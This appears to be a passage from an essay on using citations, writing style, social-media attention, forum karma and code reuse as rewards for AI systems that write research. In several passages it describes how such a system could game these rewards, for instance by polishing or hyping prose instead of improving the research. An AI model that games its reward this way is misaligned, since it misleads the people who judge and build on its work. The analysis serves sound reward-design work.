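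Using live citations as the reward would keep the topics current, but the feedback would arrive years after the system wrote the paper. A system that waited for three-year counts before each update could make only three updates in a decade. Publishing thousands of papers at once would provide more data for each update but wouldn't make updates more frequent. The research community would also have changed by the time the counts arrived, so the system would be learning what readers wanted three years earlier.

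Shortening the citation window gives a developer newer papers and faster feedback, but it makes the counts less reliable and treats novel work less fairly. A sensible check would be to train the model on older papers and test it on newer ones about topics that barely appeared in the training data. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model had mainly learned which topics used to be fashionable.

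### Popular because important

Perhaps a reward should favour popular topics. Researchers have good reasons to work on problems that are important and solvable, so a topic's popularity may be a sign that it deserves attention. Chu and Evans acknowledge that a small field may explore several directions until it finds a productive set of ideas, which then attracts more researchers. On this account, a few papers receive most of the citations because they are the best foundation for later work. Hao and colleagues also note that overlapping research can help with replication and lead to practical solutions sooner.

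This reply is partly right. Many people study language models because the models are useful and increasingly powerful, and a reward that ignored this would discard information. But topics also become popular for reasons that have little to do with their importance. In the natural sciences, AI research concentrated on topics with plenty of data, regardless of their earlier impact. Researchers can also choose a topic because others have chosen it, so a topic's popularity may reflect only a few independent judgements.

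Another paper on a popular topic may not be important, even when the topic is. Suppose the value of an extra paper equals the importance of the topic divided by the number of papers already written on it, so that each new paper adds less than the last. A popular topic has an importance of 10 and 1,000 papers, and a neglected one has an importance of 1 and 10 papers. The next paper is worth 10/1,000 = 0.01 on the popular topic and 1/10 = 0.1 on the neglected one, which is ten times as much even though the neglected topic is a tenth as important.

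Returns don't always diminish this quickly, and a tenth paper may be worth more than the first if it completes a useful method. But citation counts don't measure how much a field would lose if a paper had never existed. On a crowded topic, another group might have published nearly the same result a month later, and the earlier paper would still get the citations.

A developer could have people choose the topics and use citations only to compare papers on the same topic. The developer would then have to match papers more narrowly than by broad field, which would leave fewer pairs to train on. Human judgement about topics is fallible too, but people can at least ask which important problems nobody is working on.

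## Writing style, readability and titles

Two papers on the same topic can report equally good research but differ in how well they are written. Readers respond to that difference, and a language model can change a paper's prose without doing new research.

### How formulas score prose

Large studies usually measure readability with a formula. Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, used the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the school grade a reader must have reached to understand a text:

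grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Here are two invented sentences about the same experiment:

- "We taught the model to lie and then tested whether a simple probe could catch it."
- "We induced deception in the model and subsequently evaluated detection by a simple probe."

The first has 16 words and 20 syllables, which gives a grade of 5.4. The second has 14 words and 28 syllables, which gives 13.5. The older Flesch reading ease score uses the same two inputs, but a higher score means easier text.

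The first sentence is easier to read, but the formula would still give it a grade of 5.4 if its words were in reverse order. The formula treats "probe" as an easy word because it has one syllable, although here it means a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Many technical terms are short, familiar words with a special meaning. *Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of "bias", which can be a voltage in electronics, and "attack", which in chemistry can mean adding atoms to a molecule.

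Acronyms cause a similar problem. *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature* (Barnett and Doubleday, 2020) quotes an abstract that compares models called ADO, B-AE-D, B-AE-D-C and "updated BODE". A program might count some of these as short, simple words.

A single score can also hide opposing changes. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. In 2024 their vocabulary became sharply more complex while their sentence structure became simpler.

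### Titles

The evidence for short titles is weak, though advice to authors often favours them. Letchford, Moat and Preis (2015), in *The advantage of short paper titles*, collected the 20,000 most cited papers from each year between 2007 and 2013. For 2010, the Kendall correlation between title length and citations was −0.07, which means that, ignoring ties, the paper with the shorter title had more citations in 53.5% of pairs of papers.

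After Letchford and colleagues adjusted for the journal, the correlation between title length and citations shrank to −0.02, meaning that the paper with the shorter title had more citations in 51% of pairs. For papers from 2011 to 2013, the correlation disappeared. Journals with shorter titles did have more citations per paper, perhaps because prestigious journals limit title length. The sample covers only the most cited 1% to 1.5% of papers, and this restricted range may hide a stronger relationship. But *Title, abstract and keywords*, a 2024 review by Pottier, Lagisz and colleagues, cites three studies that found an advantage for short titles, two that found one for long titles and five that found no relationship.

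Other features of titles have larger estimated effects. Heard, Cull and White (2023), in *If this title is funny, will you cite me?*, tracked citations to 1,064 papers that nine ecology and evolution journals published in 2000 and 2001. The table converts their model's estimates into percentages:

| Feature of the title | Difference in citations |
|---|---|
| Colon or dash | +52% |
| Full sentence stating the result | +18% |
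| Question | +4% |
| Genus or species name | −32% |
| Acronym | −41% |

These estimates are less certain than the tiny p-values suggest. Heard and colleagues used Poisson regression, the method that Raff criticised in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's analysis. Their counts ranged from zero to over 2,300, with a mean of 111, so a few very popular papers could strongly influence the result.

In *The relationship between manuscript title structure and success*, Fox and Burns (2015) studied 2,435 papers from one ecology journal and found that neither subtitles nor title length predicted citations. Like Heard and colleagues, they found that papers with species names in their titles received fewer citations. In a separate set of 6,257 submissions, editors were also less likely to send such papers out for review. These papers may really be narrower, but Heard and colleagues found that researchers cited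 their own papers with species names in the title slightly more than their other papers, so readers may be underestimating them.

Studies disagree about whether funny titles raise or lower citations. Ten people rated the titles in Heard and colleagues' collection from 0 (serious) to 6 (extremely funny), and "Nice Snake, Shame About the Legs" scored highest. Papers with the funniest titles had about 20% fewer citations than those with the most serious titles, but 82% fewer self-citations. Because authors know their own papers whatever the title, Heard and colleagues treat self-citations as a measure of importance and conclude that authors give funny titles to their less important papers. After correcting for importance, they found that papers with the funniest titles had about twice as many citations as those with the most serious titles.

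The correction is clever but not very reliable. Authors cite themselves mostly when they continue a line of work, so an important one-off paper would look unimportant. Heard and colleagues also review earlier studies that didn't use the correction. One found that psychology papers with funny titles received slightly fewer citations, and two others found no difference.

### Jargon and abstracts

Jargon might put readers off, or it might help specialists find a paper. Alejandro Martínez and Stefano Mammola studied research on caves, which attracts people from many disciplines. Papers with more jargon in the title and abstract had fewer citations, according to The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021). None of the papers with more than 450 citations had jargon in the title. Martínez and Mammola claim in their own title, quoted in Daily Nous' *Jargon & Citation in Philosophy*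 (2021), that specialised terminology "reduces" citations, but a correlation can't establish that.

The relationship between jargon and citations varies by field. Lucy and colleagues measured jargon in 12 million abstracts and, for a large subset, compared it with the papers' citations over the next five years. Papers with more specialised words tended to receive fewer citations in computer science and biology but more in mathematics, physics and psychology. In computer science, though, papers that used more ordinary words with specialised meanings tended to receive more citations.

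Specialised words were more consistently linked to a narrow audience. In all 19 fields, papers that used more of them had less interdisciplinary impact, which measures how many subfields cite a paper, how evenly the citations are spread across them and how different the subfields are. A reward based on total citations could therefore favour jargon in some fields even if it discourages readers from other fields. That would put novel work at a further disadvantage, because it gains most of its later citations from other fields.

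Papers whose abstracts follow the usual advice to be brief and simple seem to get fewer citations. *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science* (Weinberger, Evans and Allesina, 2015) compared more than one million abstracts from eight disciplines with others from the same journal. Papers with shorter abstracts had fewer citations, as did those whose abstracts used more common or easy words. Papers whose abstracts used superlatives or words such as "novel" and "crucial" had more citations.

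The effects were modest. A difference of one standard deviation in a feature changed citations by between −7.2% (for shorter abstracts in geology) and +4.6% (for words signalling novelty in mathematics). Weinberger and colleagues suspect that longer, more detailed abstracts are easier to find with a search engine. If so, the extra citations come from the search terms in the abstract and aren't evidence that readers enjoy difficult prose. Pottier and colleagues cite a more recent meta-analysis that instead found fewer citations for complex abstracts.

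### Editing the same paper

None of these studies can separate good writing from a paper's other strengths. Feld and colleagues did so by editing papers without changing the research. They collected 30 papers from 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand, only four of whom were native English speakers. Two professional editors spent a total of six hours on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction, and the students checked that the meaning had not changed.

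Thirty economists and 18 writing experts then each judged five original papers and five edited ones. Nobody saw both versions of the same paper or knew that editors had worked on any of them. The writing experts rated the edited versions 0.60 standard deviations higher for writing quality, or 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Flesch-Kincaid grade of the introductions fell only from 15.3 to 14.7, so a readability formula might not detect an improvement that experts consider large.

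The economists rated the overall quality of the edited papers 0.20 standard deviations higher. Their stated chance of accepting a paper for a conference rose by 8.4 percentage points from an average of 59%. Their estimate of its chance of appearing in a good journal rose by 4.1 points from 33%. The chance of rejecting a paper without review fell by 5.1 points, but this change was not statistically significant.

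Editing seemed to help badly written papers most. It raised their probability of conference acceptance by 11.1 points, compared with 5.8 points for papers that were already well written, but this difference could be due to chance.

The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, and prose may matter less to a referee who spends a day checking the analysis. Quick judgements are still relevant to a reward, especially one from a model given only titles and abstracts.

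An older experiment had the opposite result. In 1980, Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts thought less of the easier-to-read versions. Feld and colleagues' study deserves more weight because it is larger, used professional editors and tested whole papers. Still, it covers only student papers in one discipline, and established researchers might gain less from editing.

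### When polish became cheap

Language models have made this kind of editing available to almost everyone. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether prose still indicated quality in more than 260,000 preprints from January 2023 to June 2024. To identify AI-assisted abstracts, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They measured writing complexity as the negative of the Flesch reading ease score and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a proxy for quality.

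Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers without signs of AI assistance, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed venue. AI-assisted papers had more complex prose on average, but the more complex ones were less likely to be published. This reversal appeared in all three preprint archives and in the review scores of 7,243 ICLR 2024 submissions, including rejected papers. The pattern was the same for longer words and for promotional language.

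The positive link in human papers can be consistent with the editing experiment, where clearer versions did better. Careful researchers may write complex prose because they have complicated things to report, and they might do even better if they wrote more simply. A reward model trained on published papers would learn the correlation, and could therefore give a higher score to the version of a paper that human readers like less.

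The reversal doesn't prove that AI assistance makes papers worse. The detector probably misses model-written text that authors have heavily edited, so the papers it flags may come disproportionately from less careful authors. Among the flagged papers, very complex prose might indicate only that the model wrote more of the abstract. Publication is also a noisy measure of quality, and papers from 2024 had only a few months to be published.

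A reward model trained on papers from before ChatGPT could learn to associate complex prose with better outcomes, an association that still held in 2023 and 2024 for papers written without AI. If an AI system learned to write complex prose to raise its score, its style would be one that went with worse outcomes among AI-assisted papers. There would also be more AI-assisted papers to judge, since authors who adopted language models posted 36% to 60% more preprints than similar authors who didn't, depending on the archive.

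### Whether a reward should count style

There is a good case for rewarding clear writing, because other researchers can't check an argument or apply a method that they don't understand. Feld and colleagues regard writing as an important part of a paper's quality, and cite an experiment by Freeling and colleagues in which improving the writing of scientific abstracts helped undergraduates understand them. Clarity may be especially valuable in alignment research, where careful reading is often the main check.

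Style is probably the easiest thing for an AI system to improve. A better experiment may take days of computing, whereas a model can rewrite an abstract in seconds. If both changes raise the reward by the same amount, the system will learn to rewrite abstracts before it learns to run better experiments. The students in Freeling's experiment also became more confident that they had understood the text, which is helpful when the text is right but could make a mistaken argument more persuasive.

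A preference for clarity might do limited harm, because once every draft is easy to read, the system has to improve something else to raise its reward. A preference for promotional language is more worrying, since an author can always make a claim sound more important.

### Testing a reward by rewriting

A developer can measure how much a reward depends on style by adapting Feld and colleagues' design. The developer would take a few hundred abstracts of varying quality and have a language model write plain, technical and promotional versions of each. A fourth version would paraphrase the original without deliberately changing its style, to test whether the reward responds to AI rewriting in general. Specialists would have to confirm that every version kept all the original's claims, numbers and caveats. A reward model can score each version of a paper independently, whereas an economist would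 remember the earlier ones.

The developer should then compare the average difference between styles with the spread of scores between papers. Suppose scores for papers in the plain style follow a bell curve, and the promotional style adds half a standard deviation. If the developer took random pairs of papers and rewrote only the lower-scoring paper in the promotional style, it would overtake the other in 28% of pairs. A reward with an effect this large would give a system a strong incentive to use promotional language.

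A difference in scores between styles isn't always a fault in the reward model, because the plain version may be more useful. To find out, the developer could insert the same error into every version of some papers and ask human experts to find it. If experts catch more errors in the plain versions, a higher score for plain prose is justified. If they catch fewer in the promotional versions and the reward model still gives those higher scores, it is rewarding work that is harder to check.

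One remedy would be to convert every draft into the same plain style before scoring it. The system would then earn little reward for polishing its prose, but also little for writing clearly. The developer could reward clarity separately, for example by testing whether readers can answer questions about the method after reading the original draft.

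## Social media attention and forum karma

A catchy title or an easy-to-read abstract probably has its quickest effect online, where readers can decide in seconds whether to share a paper. A developer who used online reactions as a reward would get feedback within days instead of years. For conceptual alignment work, which often appears first as a forum post, votes may be the only numerical signal for a long time.

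### What an attention score counts

The best-known measure of online attention is the Altmetric Attention Score, a weighted count of a paper's public mentions. According to Altmetric, the company that produces it, a newspaper article adds more than a blog post, and a blog post adds more than a post on X (formerly Twitter). A post by a doctor whom other doctors follow adds more than an automated post from a journal's press office. Hostile mentions also add to the total, and the company warns that the score "measures attention, not quality".

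Outsiders can't fully check the Altmetric score, because the weights depend partly on private ratings of news sources and Twitter users, according to Metrics Toolkit's *Altmetric Attention Score*. The Scholarly Kitchen (2021), a blog about academic publishing, tried to reproduce the score of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*. The article had one blog post, worth 5 points, and 25 tweets, worth 0.25 points each, so it should have scored about 11, but Altmetric displayed 25. Under an older set of weights, it would have scored 30.

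Some mentions come from bots rather than human readers. *TweetPap* (2021) found that nine of the ten accounts that tweeted the most arXiv papers were bots that posted new papers. Bots that post every paper barely distort a ranking, since they add about the same number of mentions to each. But their posts could easily make up most of the count for a paper that few people noticed.

### Tweets as a forecast of citations

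Early evidence that tweets predict citations was impressive. In *Can Tweets Predict Citations?*, Eysenbach (2011) studied 55 articles from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. He called an article highly tweeted if it was in the top quarter of its issue by tweets, and highly cited if it was in the top quarter by citations 17 to 29 months after publication. Nine of the 12 highly tweeted articles were also highly cited, compared with three of the other 43. If tweets and citations were unrelated, we would expect only two or three of the 12 to be highly cited.

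Of the tweets posted in the first 60 days after an article appeared, 60% came on the day of publication or the next day.

But this was a small sample from one journal, and a journal about the internet may have readers who are unusually keen on Twitter. The journal's own account tweeted about its articles more often than any other account. The relationship was also less clear when Eysenbach used a different citation database or compared ranks. *Whose research benefits more from Twitter?* describes weaker results from later studies, including de Winter's of more than 27,000 papers in *PLOS ONE* and one by Haustein and colleagues that found no correlation between retweets and citation rates.

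Eysenbach recognised that even a strong correlation between tweets and citations would have two possible explanations. Tweets might bring a paper readers who later cite it, or the same qualities might attract both tweets and citations. Tweets are a useful early forecast if shared qualities explain the correlation, but if tweets lead to citations, anyone who promotes a paper also inflates its citation count.

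### Randomised trials of promotion

Researchers can separate these explanations by choosing at random which papers to promote. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) did this with 11 life-science journals in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*. The 11 authors were active Twitter users who averaged about 15,000 followers when the experiment began, and each took one journal. In each of ten rounds, a random number generator picked five of the journal's recent articles. The scientist tweeted about the first and did not tweet about the other four.

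On the day of the tweet, people downloaded the tweeted articles 3.9 times as often as the controls. Three years later, the tweeted articles had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Other trials differed in the number of articles, the amount of promotion and the length of the follow-up:

| Field | Articles | Promotion of each article | Follow-up | Citations of promoted articles |
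|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 130 | Posts on the journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 2 years | 4.1, against 3.7 for controls |
| Cardiology | 694 | One tweet and a day of free access | 2.5 years | 12% more |
| Thoracic surgery | 112 | One tweet, retweeted by a team of 11 | 1 year | 3.1 new citations, against 0.7 |
| Headache research | 48 | A campaign across news and social media | 2 years | 11% to 19% more, depending on the database |
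| Life sciences | 550 | One tweet by a scientist with many followers | 3 years | 7% or 12% more |
| Neurosurgery | 177 | One tweet from the journal's account | 4.5 years | 12.8, against 16.5 for controls |

*Does Tweeting Improve Citations?* (Luc, Archer and colleagues, 2021) reported a much larger effect than the other studies, with tweeted thoracic surgery articles gaining more than four times as many citations as the controls in a year. These articles got more exposure than a single tweet would give, because the accounts that shared each one had about 53,000 followers between them. But the public health articles were posted repeatedly and the headache articles had a far broader campaign, and neither trial found anything close to a fourfold difference.

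Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, tried to check the result. In *Intention to Tweet* (2020), he complained that Luc and colleagues had not named the source of their citation counts. He then rebuilt the dataset from a list of titles in an earlier paper. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Tweeting Study Yields No Benefit* (2020) reports that tweeted articles had 5.5 citations and controls had 4.9 after a median of 2.4 years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Davis also found 16 editorials and three reviews among the articles, although Luc and colleagues said they had excluded both.

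Luc and colleagues replied that results at 2.4 years can't refute a result at one year. This is fair in principle, because the control articles could have caught up. But to do so, they would have had to gain almost two more citations than the tweeted articles after the first year, and they averaged only about five in total. Davis (2020), in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally*, also compared the groups year by year and found no advantage for the tweeted articles at any point. He quotes the team's refusal to share its raw data, which the team called its intellectual property. The reported gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and without the data nobody else can establish what caused it. I would give this trial very little weight.

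The cardiology result is also doubtful. Branch and colleagues point out that free access may have helped the promoted articles gain citations, and that the 12% difference is no longer significant after a correction for how widely citation counts vary.

The neurosurgery trial has the longest follow-up. In *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*, Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues (2025) found fewer citations for the promoted articles. The difference was barely significant in one analysis after one year, and not significant after 4.5 years. A tweet is unlikely to drive readers away, so the difference was probably due to chance, which can easily produce one in a trial of this size.

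Tweets may still affect citations. The p-values from the life-science trial are compatible with anything from about 15% fewer citations to 30% more. Branch and colleagues estimate that they would have needed to tweet at least 330 articles, instead of 110, to detect a 12% increase, and at least 770 to detect a 7% increase.

A large effect from one tweet is also implausible because the tweets in the life-science trial brought an average of 18 clicks on the link to the article. If those clicks had produced the whole 12% increase (1.4 citations per article), about one click in 13 would have led to a citation. Retweets and later posts would have brought some extra readers, but many followers of large science accounts are members of the public, who rarely write papers.

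A sustained campaign may have a larger effect. The headache researchers promoted articles through press releases, custom graphics, Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia as well as Twitter, and citations rose significantly in two of the three databases. They promoted only 24 articles, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

Promotion had a much clearer effect on the attention score. Promoted articles scored 1.8 times as high as controls in the life-science trial, three times as high in neurosurgery and almost seven times as high in headache research. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports a similar pattern for 162 articles. Promoted articles had a median score of 4, compared with 1 for the others, but both groups had a median of one citation after about a year.

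These increases are a serious problem for using attention as a reward. The researchers chose at random which articles to promote, so the extra attention carried no information about quality. Even when attention does reflect something about a paper, it may not reflect rigour, since psychology papers with more media coverage had a higher estimated chance of failing to replicate.

### AI papers shared by two large accounts

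None of these trials covered machine learning, where many researchers use social media to keep up with new papers. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied papers shared by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who regularly post new AI research on Twitter. AK and Komatsuzaki posted half of the papers within 24 hours of their release on arXiv.

Weissburg and colleagues matched each shared paper with one from the same year and venue that was also in the same broad bands for number of authors and the authors' citation records. Among the candidates, software chose the paper with the most similar title and abstract. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their matches. For the papers Komatsuzaki shared, the medians were 31 and 12.

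These gaps are much larger than those in the more credible trials. The accounts have a large audience that follows AI research closely, so a post from them might have a stronger effect than a tweet about marine biology. But AK and Komatsuzaki didn't choose papers at random. They presumably picked ones they expected people to like, and if they are good at this, those papers would have had more citations even without the posts.

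Matching can remove only the differences that researchers measure. Some of the matches were also loose. In one randomly sampled pair, the shared paper described Microsoft's system for scheduling AI work across its data centres worldwide, and its partner described a platform for running machine learning on tiny devices. The first could plausibly have attracted more citations even if nobody had shared it.

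Weissburg and colleagues compared review scores to check whether shared papers and their matches were of similar quality, and found no significant difference. This check is weak because only 939 of the 7,222 pairs had scores for both papers. Review scores also barely predict citations among accepted papers, so two papers can have the same score even if one is much more likely to become popular.

The same weakness affects their attempt to correct for hidden differences, such as novelty or hype. They took the gap between shared and matched papers in the chance of being highly cited, and subtracted the gap in the chance of having high review scores. Suppose that 60% of shared papers and 45% of matched papers are highly cited, while 52% and 50% have high scores. The estimated effect of sharing is then

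(60 − 45) − (52 − 50) = 13 percentage points

This correction works only if the hidden differences raise citations and review scores by the same amount. An exciting demonstration might add ten percentage points to a paper's chance of being highly cited but only one to its chance of a high review score. The other nine points would then be wrongly counted as an effect of the tweet. The actual estimates shrank after the correction but remained above zero, which could reflect either a true effect or an incomplete correction.

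The two curators could settle the question fairly easily by listing each week the papers they would be happy to share, then posting a random half of them. AK alone shared more than 9,000 papers in about five years, so such an experiment could soon have the sample size that the life-science trial lacked.

Developers can't yet tell how far citation labels for recent AI papers reflect the tastes of a few popular social media accounts, because no one has tested it. AK also shared 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki shared, so their selections don't count as two fully separate opinions.

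### Forum karma and second votes

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum give extra weight to strong votes from high-karma members. This could make karma a better signal of research quality if long-standing members are better judges. But members earn karma when others upvote their writing, so the weighting also gives more influence to people whose views the community already likes.

A post's karma total also hides disagreement. If all votes have equal weight, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes has the same total as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. The first might be a provocative post that divided a larger audience, and the second a technical post that nearly all its readers admired.

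In LessWrong's yearly review, members nominate posts that are at least a year old and vote on them again, after they have had time to see which ideas proved useful. For posts from 2018, the correlation between karma and review votes was 0.36, or 0.43 without one post that members had heavily downvoted because of who wrote it. At these correlations, if karma and review votes were jointly normal, the post with more karma would also do better in the review in 62% to 64% of pairs.

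Only about 75 posts were in the vote, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.54. The nomination stage probably weakened the correlation by removing posts that nobody remembered. But visibility could have strengthened it, because high-karma posts stay visible for longer and members can vote only on what they have read.

When members plotted the data, the relationship looked reasonably steady up to about 150 karma and unclear above that. One member suspected an informational cascade, in which posts gain votes because they are already popular. This is possible, but few posts scored that high. Until June 2018 the site also counted every vote at the voter's full strength, which may have inflated some early totals.

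The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, held a similar vote, the Decade Review, on posts from its first decade. Young (2022), in *Improving Karma*, found a correlation of 0.47 between the review's ranking and a karma ranking adjusted for the forum's growth. He collected the top 150 posts from the review and the top 371 by karma. More than half of the review's posts were missing from the karma list, and he gave each of those a rank of 1,000.

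The correlation therefore depends heavily on whether a post made the karma list, and is weak evidence of whether karma can rank good posts correctly. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.47 would mean that posts on the karma list ranked about 40 places higher in the review than posts missing from it. Young, who calls his analysis mediocre, considers this a passing grade for karma. The missing posts are a bigger concern for a developer, because a reward that treated only the top 371 as good would have excluded more than half of the posts that members valued most in hindsight.

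*What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?* (2022) compared the karma of eight posts with one evaluator's estimates of how much each had contributed. The evaluator, Nuño Sempere, measured contributions in equivalents of a good research paper. The correlation was 0.4, but with only eight posts the true correlation could be anything from moderately negative to very strongly positive. All eight posts had won a prize, so range restriction applies here too.

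These figures are similar, but they aren't three independent confirmations that karma tracks quality. In both reviews, the same community voted twice. If its members share a mistaken assumption about alignment, they can upvote a post that relies on it and vote for the post again a year later, in which case the correlation measures how stable their opinions are.

Young's main concern is that karma favours posts the typical reader can understand and check, such as those about the community itself, over specialised criticism. Some forum members reply that high karma is a good sign of quality and only low karma is uninformative, since many good posts are too technical for most readers. If they are right, a developer could use high-karma posts as positive examples but should not treat low-karma posts as bad ones. This would complicate training on pairs, which requires labelling one post in each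 pair as worse.

One researcher spent about a month of full-time work on two LessWrong posts, which received 71 and 36 karma. He then wrote three posts in a few hours each, and they received 57, 60 and 121. He thought the quick posts did better because they contained more stories and speculation and fewer dull technical details. Five posts by one author prove very little, but if the pattern is general, a system rewarded with karma for thousands of posts would soon learn to exploit it.

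### One early upvote

Another weakness of karma is that readers can see the total before they vote. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested how much this matters on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, over five months they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to start with an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or neither. Because the assignment was random, the groups were of equal quality on average, so any lasting difference in their scores had to come from the artificial vote.

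An artificial upvote made later readers 32% more likely to give a positive rating and raised final scores by 25% on average, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes this as path dependence, meaning the result depends partly on the order in which people vote.

Artificial downvotes did not have the opposite effect, because other users corrected them. According to the researchers, both kinds of manipulation changed some opinions and led more people to vote. Because the site's users tended to upvote anyway, the extra votes offset false downvotes and added to false upvotes.

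This asymmetry is a problem for a reward based on votes. Early mistakes would at least partly cancel out across many posts if they persisted in both directions, but if only the positive ones persist, the reward favours anyone who can arrange a few friendly early votes.

The effect might be smaller on LessWrong, where readers may think harder about a long argument than about a short comment. It might also be larger, because one early vote can be worth many points and a higher total keeps a post visible for longer. The effect on the original site varied with the topic, so the 25% figure doesn't transfer directly. A forum could reduce the problem by hiding vote totals for the first day or two, and a developer could then train on the votes from that period.

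### Fast signals from a selected audience

Online signals arrive and settle quickly. In the neurosurgery trial, the average attention score of promoted articles was 4.9 after one year and 5.2 after four and a half years. Over the same period, their average citation count rose from under two to almost 13. A developer who used attention or karma could include this year's work on this year's AI systems, which a long citation window would exclude.

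Social media attention and forum karma both depend on who happens to see the work. Suppose 50 specialists read a technical post on interpretability and 40 of them give it two points each, for a total of 80. A thousand people read an easier post about the politics of AI, and 100 of them give it two points each, for a total of 200. The easier post gets more karma even though only 10% of its readers upvoted it, compared with 80% for the technical one.

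Dividing karma by the number of readers would reverse this ranking, but the two audiences still wouldn't be comparable. People who open a technical post on interpretability are probably already interested in the subject, and some of the thousand may have opened the other post because they disagreed with its title. It would be fairer to show both posts to the same readers, roughly as a review panel does.

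For developers who want to learn from forums anyway, review votes are a more sensible label than karma, because the voters have had at least a year to change their minds. However, review votes take longer to collect and cover far fewer posts. At about 75 posts a year, a decade of reviews would provide only 750 posts, many of them not about alignment. That is too few to train a reward model from scratch, but it could be enough to test whether a model trained on karma gives higher scores to the posts that the community still values later.

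## Code reuse, library adoption and uptake of methods in machine learning

Reusing someone's code takes more effort than upvoting a post, and such reuse is unusually well documented in machine learning. Researchers share code on GitHub, software packages on registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), and trained models on Hugging Face, all of which publish usage data.

### From a click to a product

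The table lists the main signals in rough order of the commitment they show:

| Signal | What it costs the user | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Star | One click on a GitHub page | GitHub displays the total |
| Fork | One click to copy a repository, usually in order to change it | GitHub displays the total |
| Download | One command, which a program can run automatically | The host logs requests for the files |
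| Import | Writing code that depends on the package, and keeping it working | Indexes read the dependencies that public code declares |
| Standard library | Maintainers review the method and support it for years | Someone checks the library's releases |
| Baseline | Researchers run the method and report its score beside their own | Someone extracts results from papers |
| Product | A company tests the method and risks money on it | Mostly private, apart from what companies disclose |

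People who star a repository may never run it. Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, asked developers why they had recently starred one of GitHub's most popular repositories. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% said they liked the project, 51.1% said they wanted to find it again and only 36.7% said they had used it or were using it. But 73% said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project, so stars can lead to use as well as reflect it.

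Signals that take more effort to give are better evidence that someone found the work useful, but they are rarer. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) reports that 32% of npm packages' repositories had no stars and 50% had no forks. Even signals that take little effort, such as likes, can be scarce. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 967,002 Hugging Face models that were at least six months old and above a minimum size, and found that only 7% had two or more likes. A reward based on likes would barely distinguish between the other 93%.

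Measures of adoption are also only partly correlated with each other. Among the 66,909 models with two or more likes, the rank correlation between likes and the past month's downloads was 0.36. If the two are roughly jointly normal after rescaling, the model with more likes also has more downloads in about 62% of pairs. *On the Popularity of GitHub Applications* (2015) found a stronger correlation of 0.68 between a package's stars and the number of other packages that depended on it, but only among JavaScript modules that were already popular.

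### Code release and citations

Papers that come with code tend to have more citations, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the code. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) compared NeurIPS papers from 2016 to 2021. In each year, the median paper with code had at least as many citations as the median paper without it. The comparison didn't adjust for topic or the authors' reputations. The share of NeurIPS papers with code rose from 27.6% in 2016 to more than 60% from 2019 onwards, so releasing code no longer makes a paper unusual.

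In *Research artifacts and citations in computer systems papers*, Frachtenberg (2022) followed 2,439 papers from 56 conferences held in 2017. After three and a half years, papers that shared code or other research materials had 75% more citations than papers that didn't. The gap fell to 34% once he controlled for features of the papers, authors and conferences. Most of the code repositories showed no development activity after publication, which suggests that many of the extra citations came from people who weren't building on the code.

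The citation advantage for sharing code is smaller or absent elsewhere. Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues (2024), in *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints*, examined 121,999 papers, only about 6% of them in computing. They found no significant advantage for sharing code, although posting a preprint was associated with 20.2% more citations. *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) estimates a 16% advantage from 337 papers that shared code. These papers had fewer raw citations than the others because they were newer, and the advantage appeared only after adjusting for age.

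The link between stars and citations also varies by field. *What Makes a Popular Academic AI Repository?* (2020) compared AI papers from the same year and found rank correlations above 0.7. *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?* (2023) found a correlation of about 0.17. Under the same assumption as before, the paper with more stars would have more citations in about 75% of pairs of AI papers, but in only 56% of pairs of software engineering papers.

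GitHub stars that correlate closely with citations may be available to a developer sooner, but they probably share many of the same faults, such as a bias toward famous authors and fashionable topics.

### Using a model or only mentioning it

Citations can measure reuse more directly if someone separates the papers that used a work from those that only mentioned it. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, did this for 1,629 foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people can adapt to many tasks. They collected 522,248 papers that cited these models. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then read three sentences of context for each citation and assigned one of three intent labels:

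- Background: the paper only mentions the model.
- Uses: the authors ran the model without changing it.
- Extends: the authors trained the model further for their own purpose.

A paper counted as an adopter if at least one of its citations had the label "uses" or "extends", so small labeling errors add up. The classifier wrongly gave one of these labels to about 4.6% of background citations. If its errors were independent, a paper with ten background citations would have a 38% chance (1 − 0.954¹⁰) of being wrongly counted as an adopter. Trišović and colleagues therefore checked samples by hand, estimated the error rate for papers with different numbers of citations, and corrected the totals.

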